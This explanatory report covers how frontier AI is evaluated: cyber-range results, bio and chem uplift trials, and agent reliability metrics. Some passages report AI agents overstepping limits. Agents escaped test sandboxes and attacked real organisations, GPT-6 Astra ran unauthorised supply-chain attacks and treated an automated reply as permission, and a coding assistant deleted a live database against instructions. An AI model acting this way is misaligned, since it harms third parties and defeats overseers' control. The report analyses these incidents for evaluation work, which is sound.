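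The newer version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version had failed there because it got stuck on the ordinary computers in the network, so the test didn't show how well it could attack industrial equipment. Officials therefore had no grounds to treat the April result as reassurance about power stations.

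AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network. The ranges had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that many companies use, and did not penalize agents for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

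### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the security design. The network has separate areas for office work, management and research, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. AISI did not deliberately build in a route to the goal, and the NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete one, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

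Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. On 1 December AISI announced that two had solved it.

| Range | Results published | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
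| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The agents received the objective but no hints. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do on its earlier ranges.

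Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence of reliability on this network (the Wilson interval runs from 76 to 100 per cent), but this is only one network, and its defences had gaps. No security team, human or AI, was watching. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. An error in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without any passwords, so the test mostly measured their ability to spread through a network, which is different from the ability to break in. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test one starting position outside the network and one inside in the next version.

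The word "hardened" makes such results harder to compare. OpenAI says a model reaches its Critical threshold if, among other things, it can carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" from only a high-level goal. Irregular found that Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", but Astra solved Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, every time. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the evaluators used different targets. To compare them, a reader needs to know which defences were switched on in each test.

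### How quickly the solvable tasks get longer

A handful of ranges is too few to estimate a trend, so AISI measures the pace of progress with its narrower, self-contained cyber tasks. It calculates each model's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability and fits a curve of the form

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time. AISI put d at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. It estimates the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. A year of progress would lengthen that to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

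The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software work. The tasks are a bigger weakness. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI estimated most of the completion times without timing anyone. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt, even under the usual token limit, so the tests can't measure the longest task it could complete. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, and in May AISI couldn't say whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

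A model that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily proportionally more dangerous. If most of the break-ins that matter take a skilled person two hours, raising the horizon from one hour to two increases the danger much more than raising it from 20 to 40. Decision-makers can easily overlook the limits of what was measured. DSIT's release said that "the duration of some cyber tasks" was doubling. In April 2026 the business secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote to British business leaders about Mythos. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports her as writing that AISI had found frontier models' capabilities in general were doubling every four months. The warning may have been sensible, but AISI had measured something much narrower than general capabilities.

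### Why a range can exaggerate or understate the danger

The absence of defenders is probably the main reason to discount a success on a range. If each of 32 steps independently had a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on in time, an agent that can perform every step would finish undisturbed in only 19 per cent of attempts (0.95^32). With a 1 per cent chance per step, it would do so in 72 per cent. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy can show which chance is more realistic. According to Diario TI, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thinks that attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable, but detection only helps if defenders react in time.

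Even at the lower figure, an attacker who tried 20 similar companies could expect to succeed about four times. If each run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, the computing for all 20 would cost less than $3,400.

The planted flaws in The Last Ones made it easier to attack than a real network. Zero Energy largely avoids this problem, but the agent only had to recover one administrator's password data. A criminal also has to steal something valuable or stop a business from working, without getting caught.

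AISI also ran its tests without the developer's safeguards. A criminal using the public version of Astra has to get past those safeguards, so the results overstate what that person can do today. The protection may not last, because anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer watching, and these models are catching up. AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed closed models by about 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

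Other features of the tests make a range score too low. A well-funded attacker can spend more on tokens than AISI did and write better software around the model. A skilled person can also help when the agent gets stuck. On Cooling Tower, for example, the April version might have handled the industrial computers if somebody had got it past the ordinary ones. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

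The simulated network, Zero Energy, may also be more secure than many live networks, Haigh noted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. It had no users to trick and no neglected old systems. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports an NCSC finding that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through applications open to the public, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. An attacker with a stolen account starts with a working password, which the agents in Zero Energy did not have.

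AISI described its December findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable description of the models' ability, since they might do better with more help. But the result is not a minimum success rate against real companies, because a competent security team could reduce that rate to far below anything AISI measured. Haigh concluded that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British business networks by themselves. That conclusion rests on both the test and the NCSC's knowledge of how poorly many organisations protect themselves.

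### Attacks and repairs outside the test

The NCSC's annual review for 2026 provides evidence from real attacks to compare with test results. It covers the year to 31 August, in which the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant. Most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. The NCSC observed attackers using AI, but none of that use had made a new class of attack possible. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian groups have adapted and retrained open models for their own purposes.

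These findings suggest that AI had so far mainly made existing kinds of attack faster and cheaper. They are weaker evidence about the latest models, because the year under review ended three days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The count also depends on reports from victims, who may not know whether the intruder used AI.

More serious cases followed in the autumn. The Jakarta Post lists AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British target was the Department for Work and Pensions, and many of its online benefits services were still down on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The British government had not said who was responsible. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a better-written phishing email to an agent that did all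 the work, so these attacks can't yet confirm or contradict the range results.

Defenders have used the same abilities in two British pilot schemes, where frontier models helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar exercise on the institute's own cloud platform. These exercises are better evidence than any puzzle that models can find faults nobody planted. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because defenders have permission and inside knowledge, and finding a fault is only part of exploiting it. The figure of 1,000 would also be more informative if the government had said how serious the faults were and how many an ordinary scanning tool would have found. AISI has said that it will track how well AI performs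 in authorised break-in attempts on real systems, which would provide more direct evidence.

### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, some agents acted outside the limits of their tests. OpenAI's models escaped an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. At AISI, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm.

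The incidents show that agents can apply some of their skills from a practice network to live systems, but not how often this would happen elsewhere. AISI's test conditions were deliberately permissive, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI notes that the prompt had identified which networks the agents were allowed to attack, but this was not enough to prevent the behaviour.

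AISI has since changed how it designs tests. Its cyber evaluators used to allow internet access by default and must now justify it each time. AISI is adding finer controls on what an agent can reach, and monitoring that can block a forbidden action during a test. In July, its general security monitoring raised an alert only after some of the damage was possible. AISI also checks more carefully that each task can be solved by the intended route, and advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions. OpenAI has also tightened network access, confined its agents more strictly, and centralised its response to incidents.

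AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and worked with GitHub, the software platform involved, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties and told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery. AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The NCSC warned that detection after the fact would not be enough and called for real-time oversight and clear response plans.

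British ministers are still considering how serious AI incidents and near misses should be identified and reported to government. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the plans set no timetable and placed no obligation on AI developers.

Isolating a test from the internet also changes how its score should be interpreted. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off and separately monitored the models to keep them within the test, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The Astra models' success is more impressive given that restriction. If they had failed, it would have been unclear whether an attacker with access to online documentation and tools would have done better.

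### Ability and inclination

On a cyber range, the tester tells the agent to attack, so the result shows what the agent can do for someone who wants to attack a network. That is the right thing to measure for a security agency worried about criminals, because a criminal would also tell the agent to attack. An organisation that lets an agent work on its own network also needs to know whether the agent would attack something without permission.

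Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI measured how often models tampered with simulated software outside the scope of a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI made the instructions clearer, limiting the test to a list of local systems.

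A rate of completed attacks mixes inclination with ability:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had both attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, success rates of 97 and 21 per cent would produce almost exactly the published figures, even though the two models were equally inclined to attack. AISI did find that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the other two models, so ability is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But a tester who wants to compare inclinations should report attempts separately from successes.

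The design of the simulation also affected what Astra did. Astra often asked for permission, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The rate might have been lower if the reply had been "no". AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

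OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This result and AISI's could both be right, because the two tests put the models in different situations. Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday programming and worse in a difficult hacking exercise with the cyber filters off. An agency that wants a coding assistant would learn more from OpenAI's test, though OpenAI sells the model. AISI's result matters more to anyone planning to let Astra run security tests.

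## What does a biology or chemistry test say about weapons risk?

Evaluators cannot let a volunteer make a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps, whereas they can let an agent carry out a whole cyberattack on a simulated network. Every biology or chemistry test therefore replaces the weapon with something safer: written questions, tasks on a computer, or laboratory work with harmless materials. Written questions are by far the cheapest, and models now answer many of them better than experts do.

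### High scores on written tests

The non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* describes an early comparison in which models also beat human chemists in every topic area, but couldn't reliably judge whether their own answers were right.

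Test creators have responded with harder tests. Models had come close to the maximum score, or passed human level, on parts of LAB-Bench, so its successor, *LABBench2* (2026), provides more than 1,900 new biology research tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives agents tasks that require both biology and software skills, and leading models already match or exceed experts on it. *ABC-Bench* also reports that one of OpenAI's smaller models wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. A model might replace some of the manual skill needed by someone with access to such a robot.

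*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what benchmark data can show about new AI capabilities. Like NIST's mixed models, its method estimates both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. Many of the tasks no longer provided useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk, so an average over a whole benchmark can hide those gains.

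A low score on a written test is still useful, because a model that can't answer basic questions even after good elicitation probably can't guide anyone through the work. A high score removes that reassurance, but it doesn't show that a person could use the model to make anything.

### From a correct answer to a weapon

Somebody first has to want to cause mass harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people with that motive rarely have the expertise and resources to do it. The person then needs a workable plan and has to recognise that it is workable. They have to obtain materials and equipment without being stopped, do the laboratory work, and find out what went wrong when it fails. After that they must produce enough of the substance or organism, keep it effective and release it in a way that reaches people. The authorities may also detect the attempt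 or limit the damage.

A contributor to the forum discussion *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* notes that an infectious organism can multiply by spreading from person to person, whereas the amount of a chemical made and released usually limits the harm. Help with producing larger quantities may therefore matter more for chemical weapons than for biological ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has a 50 per cent chance of finding a correct plan and a 2 per cent chance of completing everything that follows, so the overall chance of success is 1 per cent. A model that helps only with the plan can raise that to 2 per cent at most, however well it scores on written questions. A model that always supplies a correct plan and also doubles the chance of completing the later steps raises it to 4 per cent. Testers therefore need to know which step most limits success. CSIS's *Substantive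 Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* asks evaluators to specify the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise.

Uplift studies come closer to answering this than written tests do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer.

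All of that work was done on computers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models used (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A laboratory trial with models of the same generation had a very different result.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest published trial of this kind ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants had at most two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could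 also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the assignment. They then had 39 four-hour sessions, in which they worked alone and received no instruction except on safety. The researchers gave them goals but no procedures, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The five tasks together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the core sequence of steps: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

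The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with internet only (6.6 per cent). The numbers of people in the table are derived from the published rates, differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only (of 76) | With AI (of 77) | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
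|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 | 63 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing the harmless virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. But the interval for the core tasks is so wide that AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

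The trial had too little statistical power because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, or about 14 people against 31. Only five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 completions for the planned test to find a significant difference. The researchers calculate that they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17 per cent.

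The trial therefore gives good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virus producers within eight weeks. It can't show that the models gave no help, and it would probably have missed an effect that nearly doubled the number of people who succeeded.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet, about 14 would succeed with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5 per cent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, and it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results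 on one to inform estimates for another. Its result is better treated as a starting estimate for later trials than as a finding as reliable as the main result.

The AI group also made more partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Getting further in eight weeks may matter to a government worried about people who keep trying, even if few finish.

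The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, so the trial left out the steps where a real person might be caught or run out of money. It also split the work into separate tasks. But participants couldn't ask another person for help, study at home or continue after the eighth week, and a determined group could do all three.

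### Wrong advice and missing skill

The small effect has two likely explanations, with different implications for newer models. Novices may have failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, the manual skill and judgement that no text can teach, in which case a more accurate chatbot may not help them much. Or they may have failed because the chatbot gave bad advice, a problem the next model could fix.

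Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. In molecular cloning, the models frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. An expert might have noticed these errors, but novices often can't. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no quicker to request the right ones.

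Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was common. They conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. For example, a 2026 model chose the correct DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had chosen wrong ones. That improvement makes the trial weaker evidence about current models, but it doesn't show how many novices would succeed with the better advice.

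The skill barrier may also be lower than experts assume. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience for security is a poor strategy. The trial partly supports this. Of the 76 people without AI, 42 taught themselves to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend on a mentor, but only five completed the whole core sequence.

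Published trials with 2026 models provide much weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a rival model. Graders looked for 14 elements that a plan would need to work in a laboratory. Beam users submitted fewer plans that scored above zero than Kimi K3 users did, and their best score was lower. Nobody tried the plans, so the trial did not test manual skill, access to materials or whether the instructions would have worked. Reflection says its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage. As of early December 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published.

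### DualChem

The newest official test in this area is DualChem, which Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, published in October 2026 as the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The questions cover areas such as designing molecules and the procedures for making them. They are realistic, and their answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks asked for plainly harmful help. Scale has kept the questions private so that models can't have learned them.

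Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about 50 per cent of the 600 questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. If the questions are independent, the 95 per cent interval around either figure is about four percentage points each way, narrow enough to distinguish a typical model from the best ones.

Models often rated the risk of a question differently from the experts, and they usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that she would have expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but the models showed no such pattern. Answering most of these questions isn't necessarily a mistake, because many people who ask them are students or working chemists. The lack of extra refusals in the high-risk, low-benefit cases is more worrying, since it suggests that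 the models weren't weighing risk against benefit at all.

DualChem measures a model's chemical knowledge, judgement of risk and willingness to answer. A government should read the three separately, because refusals can hide knowledge and a model that answers everything may often be wrong.

Sehwag said one aim of DualChem was to find out how much uplift a novice can get from a model. DualChem can't measure that because it doesn't test novices, either with or without a model. It can help evaluators decide which models to test in an uplift study, and it could supply some of the questions.

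### Designing an uplift study

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) includes advice on uplift studies of general-purpose AI. The advice follows the stages of a study, from design through implementation and execution to documentation, and draws on established practices from fields such as psychology, economics and biology. Four design choices largely determine what a result means, and the studies above illustrate each of them.

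The first is the comparison group. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, which is the International Network's example of a status quo. They had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines to keep the control group free of AI. Reflection instead compared its model with another model, which suits a developer who wants to know whether a release would add to the existing danger. The two comparisons can lead to different decisions. If each of five successive models helped people 1.2 times as much as the one before, every release would look like a small step, but the fifth would help them about 2.5 times as much as the model that preceded the first.

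The participants should resemble the people the government is worried about. A trial with students doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, or what a state laboratory could achieve. Participants' skill with AI can also affect the results. In the Cambridge trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been the quickest way to get help.

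A trial's length can change its result. Half the participants in the AI group had grown cells after about 31 days, compared with about 45 days in the internet group. If the trial had stopped after five weeks, the gap on this task would probably have looked larger than it did at the end. A short trial measures how quickly people get started more than what they can eventually do.

The outcome should be as close to the real danger as safety allows, and the researchers should choose it before they see any results. Completing a task is a clearer outcome than a high mark for a written plan, but if almost nobody completes it, the trial can't detect much. Hong and colleagues recorded intermediate steps, which provide some information even when few participants finish. After the trial, they also changed the threshold for success in virus production to match what staff could achieve with the small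 amounts of material supplied. They did this before learning which group each participant was in, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

Researchers also need a good estimate of the success rate without AI to choose the number of participants. If that rate is 6.6 per cent, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, more than three times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to get this estimate right, or longer trials so that more people have time to finish.

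### Precaution before proof

In 2025, before the laboratory trial reported its results, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Hindustan Times reports that scores on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test influenced these decisions. High scores on written tests are weak evidence that a model is dangerous, but they removed an earlier reason to believe that the models were safe.

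The companies had little evidence about uplift, as the trials of Anthropic's models show. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant uplift. A 2025 laboratory trial also found no evidence of uplift, but with only eight participants it could easily have missed even a large effect. Another controlled trial reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, without a statistical test.

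A ratio alone is also a poor basis for a threshold. An uplift of 2.5 times could mean that 2.5 per cent of people succeed instead of 1 per cent, or that 50 per cent succeed instead of 20 per cent, which would be much more alarming. Even if a developer had agreed in advance to act at a twofold uplift per task, the laboratory trial couldn't have settled whether its models had reached that level, because the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes values both below and above two.

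Waiting for a trial that could settle the question also has a drawback, because its results may be out of date when they appear. The Cambridge trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared the following February, newer models had replaced the ones it tested. Developers can add precautions much faster than that and relax them later if the evidence allows. Britain is adding research capacity through an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's aims, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

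Safeguards reduce the risk only if they work against the people they are meant to stop. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

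## How should an agency test a system it is going to use?

An agency that buys AI to answer claimants, screen files or book travel has an advantage over a weapons tester because it can try the system on the real task or something very close to it. Tests still miss a lot. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that looked capable in internal tests and then failed in use. A New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

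### What an average leaves out

Suppose an agent handles a benefits claim correctly 90 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it handles ten claims in a row correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. An office that gives it ten claims a day would see at least one mistake on about two days in three.

If a clerk checks the agent's decisions, catches eight in ten of the mistakes and never overturns a correct one, 98 per cent of claims come out right, and the chance of getting ten in a row right rises to 82 per cent. This is why Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working alone. An agency that plans to have staff check the output should test the staff and the agent together, since nobody knows in advance how many mistakes a busy clerk will catch.

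Two agents that score 90 per cent can also fail in very different ways. One might fail only on claims of one kind, such as those from people who have worked abroad, and the agency can send those claims to its staff. Another might fail at random on one in ten claims of every kind. If the tester runs each claim only once, the two agents look much the same.

An average also doesn't show how serious the mistakes are. Suppose one agent gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and a clerk needs ten minutes to correct each one, or about 17 hours in total. A second agent gets only 20 wrong. Eighteen of those also take ten minutes each, but in the other two the agent stops somebody's payments, and each takes 40 hours to put right. The second agent is more accurate, but its mistakes take 83 hours to correct and leave two people without money.

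### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed four questions from engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. Does the system behave the same way each time? Does it still work when conditions change? Can it detect when it is likely to be wrong? How bad are its failures? They turned these questions into twelve metrics. The published version of their study covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and corrects a mistake in how an earlier version calculated consistency.

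The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent acts as a customer service representative who changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of these 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

| Property | How the researchers tested it | Main result |
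|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Low in all models |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with new formats and broken tools, but some did much worse when the wording changed |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was in its finished work | Confidence levels became more accurate, but on GAIA agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
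| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

To measure consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues calculate

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. A task that the agent always completes or always fails contributes 1, and one that it completes half the time contributes 0. The agent that fails on a single kind of claim would score 1. The agent that fails at random would score 0.64, given enough runs, although both are right 90 per cent of the time.

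If an agency wants an agent to pass doubtful cases to a person, the agent must be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which the researchers call discrimination, in the statistical sense. Confidence that is accurate on average isn't enough. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 70 per cent confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the agency no way to choose which cases to check. Discrimination had generally improved in recent models on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models.

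The safety score can obscure rare serious violations, which is a weakness for public work. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity, with minor violations counted as 0.25 and serious ones as 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1 per cent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits minor violations in 4 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues also publish the violations by severity, and they leave safety out of their overall score so that good results on other measures can't hide rare disasters. But with only 26 tasks run five times each, an agent with no recorded violations could still have a failure rate of 2 per cent or more, by the rule of three.

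Over the two years of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Accuracy rose much faster on both. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can do a task in more ways and don't always do it the same way. The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and its newest models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the next generation could do better. Still, the findings are good evidence that a buyer can't assume a more accurate model is also more reliable.

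Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance on automated benchmarks, says the draft concentrates on capability, even though NIST's own framework for managing AI risk treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI. The draft presents the number of trials per item mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement, along with reworded prompts, deliberate faults and questions about the agent's confidence. It also recommends that evaluators report the worst outcomes alongside the average, and say whether a claim about an agent assumes that a person will check its work.

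According to the comment, most agents can't predict which tasks they will get right. Results on this were somewhat better in the published study, which tested newer models. The study's results support repeated runs more clearly, since consistency was still low in all 15 models.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two properties, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. A benefits agency might test for these by checking whether staff can reverse a wrong payment and whether they can stop the agent halfway through a batch.

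### Following a whole task in a real setting

Even a repeated benchmark uses tasks tidied up so that a computer can mark them. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that this can make scores too high or too low. Scores can be too high because developers can train on tasks precise enough to mark automatically, and too low because a capable agent may fail when a website requires proof that it is human.

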